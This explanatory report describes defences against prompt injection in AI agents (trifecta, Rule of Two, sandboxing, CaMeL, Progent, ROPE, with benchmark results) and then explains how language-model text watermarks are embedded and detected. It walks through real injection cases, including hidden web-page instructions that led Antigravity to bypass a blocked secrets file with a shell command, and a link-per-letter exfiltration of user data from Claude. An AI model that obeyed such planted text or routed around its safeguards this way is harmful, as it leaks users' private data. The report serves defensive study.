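Developers can assume that some injections will succeed and limit what a hijacked agent can do. An email assistant that can only write drafts will at worst write a bad draft, but one that can also send them may leak the inbox. Designs range from removing a single tool to splitting the agent into parts that never see the same text. The strictest design stopped nearly every attack in tests, but agents that used it completed far fewer tasks.

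### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Removing any one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) prevents an attacker from stealing data through an agent. GitHub's official MCP server combined all three in a single tool. An agent using it could read public issues (bug reports that anyone can file), open private code repositories and submit code changes. A stranger could therefore file an issue that got the agent to put private data into a change the stranger could read. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest part to restrict, because most assistants would be much less useful without private data or outside text.

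The trifecta covers only theft, but an agent that deletes files or pays a false invoice does harm without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

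An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The bot breaks the rule if it reads mail from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends messages on its own. It satisfies the rule if it reads mail only from trusted senders, sends new messages only to trusted recipients, or sends them only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

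Meta acknowledges that an agent that satisfies the rule can still mislead its user, for instance with a false summary. Developers can also misjudge which properties a product has. EchoLeak showed that Copilot could send data out through an image address, even though Microsoft had blocked the obvious routes. Saved memories are also a risk, because the rule applies to one session at a time and a planted note can survive into the next. Developers should therefore treat any memory that outside text could have influenced as untrusted input.

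### Least privilege and sandboxing

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which other software limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Both limits apply whatever the model outputs, so an attacker cannot bypass them with more persuasive wording.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Text in the code repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent can propose changes but cannot merge them into the main code, and the repository's rules block unsafe changes. The injection may still waste time or produce a harmful proposal, but its effects do not reach the running product. OpenAI also recommends short-lived credentials limited to a single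 task and stored where the model cannot read them.

These limits work only if the agent cannot get around them. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to a file of passwords and keys that was marked as excluded in the project. The model then ran a system command that printed the file's contents (Willison). If the operating system had denied access to the file, the command would have failed too.

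Permissions also can't express everything a user means. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that renews an expiring subscription to document-signing software. The agent is allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. OpenAI's solution is to require separate approval for new commitments.

### Asking the user first

Many products pause before a risky action and ask the user to confirm it. This works only if the user reads the request and can tell that something is wrong. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. The Frontier Model Forum says confirmation prompts may create only an "illusion of oversight".

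In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026, one permission request during each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic used the result to support "auto mode", in which its coding agent, Claude Code, screens actions itself instead of asking the user every few steps. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

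Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. He describes an attack that auto mode might miss, in which the instructions for a software package include an ordinary-looking setup step that downloads a second, malicious package. Approving that step would be reasonable if the package were legitimate, so neither a person nor a model can easily judge it from the command alone.

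The study is strong evidence against relying on frequent approval prompts, but users may answer more carefully if a product asks only before a payment or a message to a new recipient. OpenAI also points out that approval before sending does not undo an earlier reading of sensitive records, which might leak by another route.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at an address fixed in advance. A malicious calendar entry cannot add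 a step or change the recipient.

The entry can still change the body of the email. John could receive a false schedule, or a fraudulent link that appears to come from a colleague. The design also does not protect against malicious text that the user pastes into the request.

Willison's dual-model pattern, from 2023, splits the work between a privileged model, which reads the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label and shows the privileged model only the label. For example, if the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the software stores it as VAR1. The privileged model can then send a message to VAR1 without seeing what VAR1 contains, so an instruction hidden there cannot influence that model.

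VAR1 may still contain an attacker's address. Some applications can reduce this risk by restricting what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A quarantined model examines each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. An injection in a file can at most cause that file to be included, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice.

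### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the dual-model pattern by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language similar to Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records the sources of every value. Before each tool call, it checks those sources against the developer's policies.

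Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in the meeting notes. The program might have four steps:

1. Open the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract an email address from the notes.
3. Open the report.
4. Send the report to the extracted address.

The interpreter labels the notes as untrusted because outsiders can edit them, and the address extracted from them gets the same label. Suppose the developer's policy allows an untrusted address only if it is in the company directory.

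An attacker first adds to the notes an instruction to forward the user's bank messages. The attack would fail even without the policy, because the program has no step that opens those messages and the quarantined model that reads the instruction has no tools.

The attacker then writes that the client's address has changed and gives the attacker's own address as the new one. The quarantined model extracts it, and the policy blocks the email because the address is not in the directory. But the policy would block a client's real new address for the same reason. The product could ask the user to decide, which brings back the problem of careless approval.

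If the attacker instead supplies the address of an employee who should not see the report, the policy allows the address and the assistant sends the report. A looser policy might accept any address from the notes, since the user told the assistant to look there. The genuine client would then receive the report, but so would the attacker in the previous case.

The same weakness affects payments. In one attack that Ma and colleagues built with AutoDojo, a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker has rewritten the file as an ordinary invoice with a false account number. They used this attack to defeat a filter, but it would also be difficult for CaMeL to stop. The account number comes from the place the user named, so a policy that permits the real payment will also permit the false one.

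CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program, and that no call can run if the sources of its inputs violate the policy. This holds however the attacker words the text. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the policy, false values that the policy permits, or what the assistant tells the user. Untrusted text can also influence a choice that the program contains. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a report only if the notes mark it as final, anyone who can edit the notes can decide whether the report is sent.

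### CaMeL's results

In the AutoDojo study, Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with its developers' code and policies. They used three of AgentDojo's four simulated environments, with 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the share of attack cases in which AutoDojo's adapted attacks succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
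|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

AgentDojo's fixed attack gave almost the same results against CaMeL, with success rates between 0% and 1.8%. The few successes from either kind of attack were all in the travel environment, with none in banking or Slack on any model. They may not have involved a forbidden tool call, because an attack can also succeed by changing the advice an assistant gives its user, which CaMeL doesn't control.

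CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 25 to 51 percentage points. It eliminated a serious risk for GPT-4o-mini, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it prevented few additional attacks in this test, while the share of completed tasks fell from 70% to 40%. A company using a model that already resists these attacks would accept that loss mainly for protection against attacks nobody has tested yet. That could be worthwhile for an agent that moves money but would be hard to justify for one that sorts newsletters.

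### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Much of this loss is hard to avoid in designs that fix the plan in advance, because some tasks depend on what the agent reads along the way. AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. Its developers reported that agents protected by CaMeL completed none of them, whichever model the agents used. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the test because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies for each environment.

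*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to reduce both problems. A language model writes a policy for each request and revises it as the agent learns more. The policy lists the permitted tool calls and the inputs each may have, and ordinary software blocks everything else. In one example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

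*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent to loosen its policy during these revisions, and that handwritten policies are prone to error. Progent's updated design addresses the first risk with a solver, a program that uses logic to check whether a new policy permits any tool call that the old one did not. Progent applies restrictions automatically but requires approval for any expansion. If one of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent cannot gain access to the email-sending tool unless someone approves it.

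Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo needed approval, which should reduce the approver's fatigue. But the approver has to distinguish Alice's legitimate request for more tools from the attacker's, the same judgement the model could not reliably make. Progent can also be set to approve all expansions automatically, which gives up the protection, or to refuse them all, which would stop the agent from completing Alice's tasks.

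Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests. However, this strict defence left most tasks unfinished when Wang and colleagues tested it on tasks that depend on outside text. The agent took 79% as long as an undefended one because Progent ended many tasks early. With Task Shield, which has a second model check each action, the agent took more than three times as long as an undefended one.

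Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, take a different approach, known as origin-based policy enforcement. ROPE does not fix the sequence of tool calls. It checks the origin of sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment, each time the agent tries to use them. A model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, then chooses a rule for each sensitive input. The rule may require the value to come from:

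- the user's request
- an authenticated source that the user named
- protected records, such as the user's completed transactions

If the user names Alice's email as a source, the mail system can check the sender to distinguish it from a stranger's email signed "Alice". Ordinary software then blocks any value that does not appear in an accepted source. The agent can therefore use an account number it has just read in Alice's email, even if no one predicted that step.

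Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write cannot reach an input guarded by such a rule. The proof assumes that the authentication works, the tools are trustworthy and the protected records stay uncontaminated. The rule would not help if Alice had been tricked into copying a fraudster's account number into her own email. The request to use the address in the meeting notes would also remain a problem, because a shared file that outsiders can edit has no authenticated author.

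The next table compares these designs on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks are AutoDojo's, except that CaMeL's results on AgentDyn come from the benchmark's developers.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
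| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

ROPE offers the best compromise in this table, although most of its developers also worked on AutoDojo. The ROPE paper reports that, on AgentDyn with the same model, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The AutoDojo study may have used more permissive rules, which would raise both task completion and attack success. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, the fixed attack succeeded against ROPE in 15.2% of cases. A proof about guarded inputs does not rule out attacks where the rules leave an input unguarded or accept too many sources.

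An application can also preserve usefulness by letting the agent correct a blocked action. In AgentVisor, the model that checks tool calls never sees the raw outside text, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly. When it rejects a call, it explains why, and the agent gets one chance to propose a safer one. The replacement call runs without a second check. Ying and colleagues report that usefulness fell by only 1.45% on average.

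Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answer the complaint about usefulness by recommending agents for narrower tasks, because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. An agent that only collects invoices loses little usefulness by following a fixed plan, and its developer has few policies to write. This is good advice for a company automating one process, but it does not help someone who wants a single assistant for everything.

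### What products use

The designs documented in products are mostly simpler than CaMeL and focus on stopping data from leaving. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the employee can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position, then building them.

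ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its tool for long web investigations. Small applications that ChatGPT creates in its Canvas workspace run in a sandbox that asks for consent before unexpected communication.

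In June 2026 OpenAI began offering a stricter Lockdown Mode to personal accounts, including free ones. It limits outgoing network requests, so injected text may still distort an answer but has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk and meant giving up some functions. Willison welcomed its use of fixed rules that injected text cannot persuade a model to override, but inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

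Fixed rules can also have gaps. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This stopped an attacker from having Claude write stolen data into a new address, but in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to get around the rule with a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links one by one, and the server recorded each visit. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed the ability to follow such links.

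Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files to an account there that an attacker would control. Antigravity's list of approved sites included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and researchers showed that images in those emails could leak links to private files.

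Companies therefore need to limit the damage a leak would do, as well as close the routes they know about. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals the credentials cannot reach the live product or run up a large bill.

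## How is a hidden mark put into generated text and found again?

To watermark text, the company's server uses a secret key to influence which token it picks next. The main methods (red–green lists, Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and textGrain) all do this, but differ in how strongly the key influences each token. A stronger influence makes the watermark easier to detect, but can distort the model's word choices or make its answers repetitive.

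### A draw that the key holder can repeat

Normally the server uses random numbers that nobody can reproduce. A watermarking server instead uses a pseudorandom function, a calculation that always returns the same output for the same input, though its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The function takes the key, the few tokens just before the current position (the window) and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number r between 0 and 1.

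For example, if the text so far is "The weather today was cold and" and the window is three tokens, the function combines the key with "was cold and". It might give "overcast" an r of 0.5 and "grey" an r of 0.7. The watermarking method then picks a token, favouring high values of r. If it picks "grey", the window becomes "cold and grey", and every candidate gets a new r.

The detector splits the text into tokens, looks at the window before each one and recomputes r. Someone writing without the key could not favour tokens with high values of r, so in unmarked text the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In marked text they tend to be higher. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, so a company can test a text without searching its users' conversations.

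Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes the French AI company's own watermark, compares watermarking to coin tosses. Someone who generates heads and tails from a secret number can regenerate the same sequence later. A fair coin would match 12 of those tosses in a row with probability 2⁻¹², or about one in 4,000. Text gives a less clear match because the model's probabilities also affect which token is chosen, so the detector has to add up weak evidence from many tokens.

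The window length is a compromise. Short windows recur often, and the key favours the same tokens each time. With long windows, changing one word removes more of the evidence, because that word is in the windows of several later tokens.

### Red–green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. At each position, the server uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it calculates probabilities. The server adds a fixed bias δ to the green tokens' logits. This multiplies their probabilities by e^δ, and the server then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1.

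Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5 and that only "overcast" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "overcast" rises to about 0.88. The bias has less effect when the model is nearly certain. A red token with a probability of 0.99 still has a probability of about 0.93 with the bias, even if all the alternatives are green. Banning red tokens would damage the text much more, since the model could not write "Mathematica" after "Principia" whenever that word was red.

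The detector counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens it tests. Chance alone would make about γT of them green, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds this average:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 90 of 200 tokens are green. Chance would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. The score is (90 − 50)/6.12, or about 6.5. If the count followed a normal distribution, an unmarked text would score this high with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 31 billion.

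However, the normal distribution is a poor approximation this far from the average. The exact binomial probability of 90 or more green tokens is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 1.5 billion, which is 20 times the normal approximation's figure. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this exact calculation instead of the z-test. Even at this higher probability, a company that flagged texts with 90 or more green tokens and tested a million unmarked texts of this length every day would expect one false alarm in about four years.

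Both calculations assume that the tokens' colours are independent. If a text repeats a phrase whose tokens happen to be green, a naive detector counts those tokens each time. Dao and colleagues therefore count each combination of a token and its context only once.

The main drawback of red–green lists is that their distortion does not average out across keys. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1 and its only rival has 0.9. Some keys make only the unlikely word green, and equally many make only its rival green. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the unlikely word's average probability over all keys is about 0.15. If that word is a mistake, the watermark makes the model choose it about 50% more often.

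### Gumbel-max

Aaronson's 2022 watermark for GPT avoids this distortion. For each candidate token, the server calculates r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for the token, and picks the token with the largest result. A low probability makes the exponent large and the result small, so an unlikely token is picked only if its r is very high.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
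| grey | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.410 |

Here the server picks "grey", although "overcast" is more probable. Over many different windows, it will still pick "overcast" 60% of the time. The server picks the first of two tokens if r₂ is less than r₁^(p₂/p₁). Because r₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is r₁^(p₂/p₁). Averaged over all values of r₁, that chance is 1/(1 + p₂/p₁), which equals p₁ because p₁ + p₂ = 1. In this example it is 1/(1 + 0.4/0.6), or 0.6. The same holds for any number of tokens.

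The detector does not know p, so it cannot repeat the whole calculation. It gives each token a score of −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1, and adds up the scores:

S = Σ −ln(1 − r)

"Grey" scores −ln(0.3), or about 1.20. An unmarked token scores 1 on average, so T unmarked tokens total T on average, with a standard deviation of √T. Their total follows a gamma distribution, which gives the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested.

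*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a variant of this method, developed by the team at Meta, with a 12-word sentence about a sleeping cat. The sentence's ten scored tokens total 23.9, which an unmarked sentence would reach with a probability of 0.00046, or about one in 2,200. This is an unusually clear case. Marked tokens in the team's experiments averaged about 1.4, so ten of them would normally total about 14, which unmarked text reaches about 11% of the time.

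With Gumbel-max, the key and the window fix every value of r, so the server always picks the same token from the same probabilities. A user who asks the same question twice can get the same answer word for word, even at a temperature meant to produce variety. That would make "try again" useless to someone who wants ten different slogans.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024 (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*), and both Google and Anthropic have adopted it. Its method, tournament sampling, first draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities using ordinary random numbers, and the same token may be drawn more than once. The candidates then compete in pairs. In each round, the key and the window determine a value of 0 or 1 for every token, and the candidate with the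 higher value wins, with ties broken at random.

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. The server draws four candidates: "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy".

| Round | Match | Values | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast v. grey | 0 v. 1 | grey |
| 1 | overcast v. windy | 0 v. 1 | windy |
| 2 | grey v. windy | 1 v. 0 | grey |

The server writes "grey". If the user asks again, the server may draw four different candidates, and another word may win.

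The detector recomputes the values of "grey" for both rounds and finds that both are 1. In unmarked text, the values average 0.5 over many tokens and rounds. In marked text the average is higher, because when two different tokens are compared, the winner has a value of 1 unless both have 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

Across all keys, either candidate in a match is equally likely to win, so the tournament is equivalent to picking one of the drawn candidates at random, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. But under a single key, they can shift a lot. One round changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − ḡ), where g is the token's value in that round and ḡ is the probability-weighted average across all tokens. With the values in the table, "grey" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 after one round. If "overcast" also has a value of 0 in the second round, "grey" rises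 to about 0.70.

This formula also keeps the method fast. Sander and colleagues tested tournaments with up to 30 rounds. Literally running a 30-round tournament would take more than a billion candidates for every token, but the server can apply the formula 30 times and then draw once. More rounds make the watermark easier to detect but leave less randomness in the draw. Anthropic says the watermark has a negligible effect on its models' speed, and it adds no tokens for users to pay for.

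The important difference between a tournament and Gumbel-max is that a tournament starts from a fresh draw of candidates, so the key does not completely determine the answer. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* prefers a tournament because it does not alter the logits and automatically weakens when one token is nearly certain, but Gumbel-max has both properties too.

To find out whether users notice the watermark, Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared their rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the rest. The test covered nearly 20 million responses, enough to detect even a small drop in average satisfaction, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. But ratings from individual users cannot show whether the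 watermark makes answers to different people's similar questions more alike.

One SynthID-Text detector averages the values into a score whose false-positive rate is easy to estimate. Dao and colleagues think products probably use a Bayesian detector instead, which learns from examples how to weigh the evidence. No formula gives this detector's false-positive rate, so its operator has to set the threshold using a sample of unmarked text. That threshold may be wrong for other kinds of text.

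### textGrain

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and published a technical report on it. The method limits the share of each token's entropy that the key may remove. The remaining entropy is ordinary randomness, so repeated answers still vary.

Xiang Li, the report's first author, explained the idea in an interview with the newspaper *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%.

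An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the key has removed 12% of the entropy. Gumbel-max removes all of it. Capping the removal at 50% would let the key push the probabilities to about 89% and 11%. Even then, an answer with a hundred such choices would almost never come out the same twice.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so textGrain has to decide how to spread the key's influence among them. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the procedure in OpenAI's report. For each new token, the server does the following:

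1. It uses the key and the window to sort the vocabulary into B blocks.
2. It uses them again to fill a table of B rows and m columns with pseudorandom numbers, and to select one column.
3. It adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
4. It assigns a probability to every cell of the table, favouring cells with high numbers as far as the cap allows.
5. It draws a block according to the probabilities in the selected column, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Both draws use ordinary random numbers.

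Step 4 is an optimal transport problem. The server chooses a probability π(b, j) for each cell, in block b and column j, to maximise Σ π(b, j)G(b, j), where G(b, j) is the cell's pseudorandom number. The probabilities in each row must sum to the model's probability for that block, and those in each column must sum to 1/m. The watermark is therefore unbiased, because averaging over all columns gives each block exactly its original probability.

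A further condition, the cap, limits the information that the column gives about the block to βH, where H is the entropy of the model's choice and β is the permitted share. If β is 0, every column has the same probabilities and the text carries no watermark.

In Li's example, with one word in each block and two columns, the table could look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.35 | 0.15 |
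| cold | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, matching the model's probabilities. If the key selects column 1, the server writes "warm" with a probability of 0.35/0.5, or 70%.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the blocks, the table and the selected column for each token, and looks up the number in the token's cell. It converts this number to a value Y that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text. It then calculates Σ −ln(1 − Y) and compares the total with the gamma distribution, as for Gumbel-max. OpenAI's detector scores only the first occurrence of each window.

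The server has to solve the transport problem for every token. Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own version of textGrain, and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down one. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max in highly predictable text. They attribute this to the cap on the number of columns and show that another method with the same cap could avoid the loss. Their proof concerns very long texts, so it gives little indication of how much detection suffers in an answer of a few hundred tokens.

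### How the methods compare

Sander and colleagues measured that directly. They generated 200-token answers to general questions with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and tuned the methods so that repeated answers varied equally across methods. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The table also shows results with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a drafted token, the server draws a replacement. Most of the methods drew it with a different key, which made the watermark harder to find.

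| Method | Answers detected, normal generation | Answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal (Meta's earlier method) | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta's new method) | 91% | 89% |

The differences among SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 are within the margin of error without speculative decoding. With textGrain's own procedure for speculative decoding, 84% of answers are detected, but each round yields 5% fewer tokens.

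These results come from a company testing its own method against its own versions of some competing methods. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. Mistral reports that its own watermark outperforms SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. All three companies are unlikely to be right in general, and the ranking probably depends on the model, the kind of text and how the server generates it.

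### What "distortion-free" means

A watermark is distortion-free if each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the probability the model gave it. Gumbel-max, textGrain and the form of SynthID-Text described above meet this definition. Red–green lists do not, because they raised the unlikely word's average probability from 10% to 15%.

A company, however, normally uses only one key, or a few, for everything it generates. Suppose a story contains the words "the sky was" ten times, and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely each time. Without a watermark, the same word would follow all ten times in only one story in 512. With Gumbel-max and a window of three tokens, the same word follows every time. Half of all keys would produce "overcast" and half "grey", so the method is still distortion-free by the definition, but the repetition makes the story plainly odd.

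Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) lists Aaronson's method among those that systematically bias a model's output, noticeably so for some prompts, while Sander and colleagues call the same method distortion-free. The two descriptions are compatible because the probability of each token is right on average, but the probability of a whole text is wrong if windows repeat.

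Sander and colleagues therefore distinguish between preserving the distribution of each token and the stronger property of preserving the distribution of the entire answer. A server can preserve the entire answer's distribution by using the key only the first time a window appears in that answer, and ordinary random numbers after that. This removes some of the signal. In long stretches of model reasoning, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model answered general questions, and 34% did when it wrote code.

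Even so, separate answers are not independent, because the key favours the same tokens in any two texts that contain the same window. Mistral reduces the effect by choosing one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. TextSeal switches at random between two keys, and SynthID-Text and textGrain rely on ordinary randomness within each choice. These methods weaken the pattern, but a detectable watermark under a fixed key always leaves some pattern across many texts.

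False-positive rates are also averages over possible keys. The gamma and binomial calculations assume that the key is random, but a company tests every text with the key it has. In a simple example from Dao and colleagues, nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, so the average rate is 1%. A company with the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it expected.

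### Why short, factual and code passages carry little signal

Aaronson points out in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that most answers could have been written in an enormous number of equally good versions, so a watermark can be hidden in the choice among them. How strong a mark the text can carry depends on the entropy of each token choice. With Gumbel-max, a token chosen from n equally likely candidates scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. With only one candidate, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text. It rises to 1.5 with two candidates and about 2.08 with four.

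The signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If every token is an even choice between two words, the average total is 2.5 standard deviations above that of unmarked text after 25 tokens and 5 after 100. If the model instead gives one word a 95% probability and the other 5%, the average score per token is only about 1.16, and the text needs about 960 tokens to reach 5 standard deviations.

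OpenAI's detector found the watermark more often in longer passages. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo reports that the rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

Sander and colleagues found a similar gap for code. At 256 tokens, textGrain detected 46% of answers to programming problems and SynthID-Text detected 50%, while both detected 89% of 200-token answers to general questions. Answers to mathematics problems were even harder to detect. With speculative decoding, the best method in their test detected 41% of answers to competition problems, even at 2,048 tokens.

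Code leaves a model few free choices because changing a single symbol may make a program fail. Anthropic notes that comments, which explain the code to human readers and don't affect how it runs, can still carry the watermark. Variable names probably leave some freedom too, but the model has to repeat a name once it has chosen it, so later uses add little to the watermark.

A tournament automatically has less influence on predictable text. If one token has a probability of 0.94, all four candidates are that token 78% of the time, and it wins whatever its values are. Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one answer is correct. This describes the usual result but could mislead, because the server uses only the model's probabilities and treats facts and matters of style alike. If the model gives substantial probability to both 1686 and 1687 as a book's publication date,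 the key can influence which one it writes. Averaged across keys, each date keeps its original probability, so the watermark doesn't make the wrong date more likely overall.

At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so even a long text cannot carry a distortion-free watermark.

A better detector can recover some of the signal by using another language model to estimate the entropy at each position and giving less weight to predictable tokens. In the tests by Sander and colleagues, this raised the detection rate for 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the method. The company does not have to change how it generates text, but running a second model adds computation to each test.

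Sander and colleagues prove that no detector can get more evidence per token from a distortion-free watermark than the entropy the key removes. As a rough guide, each bit of evidence halves the false-positive rate a detector can achieve, so a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If tokens have an average entropy of 0.1 bits and the key removes half of it, a passage needs at least 200 tokens. With ten times the entropy, 20 tokens could in theory be enough. Real detectors fall short of this limit and need longer passages.

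*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a detector that works if any continuous stretch of the model's output has enough entropy. The watermark in a report full of tables and formulas might therefore be detectable from the introduction alone.

Detection depends heavily on the text, so a detection rate means little without the subject and length it applies to. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that the methods performed inconsistently across them. Language can matter too. Li told *China Science Daily* that textGrain should in principle work in any language, but that settings tuned for English, including the entropy budget, would need adjusting for Chinese.

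## Which products mark their text, and what does the law require?

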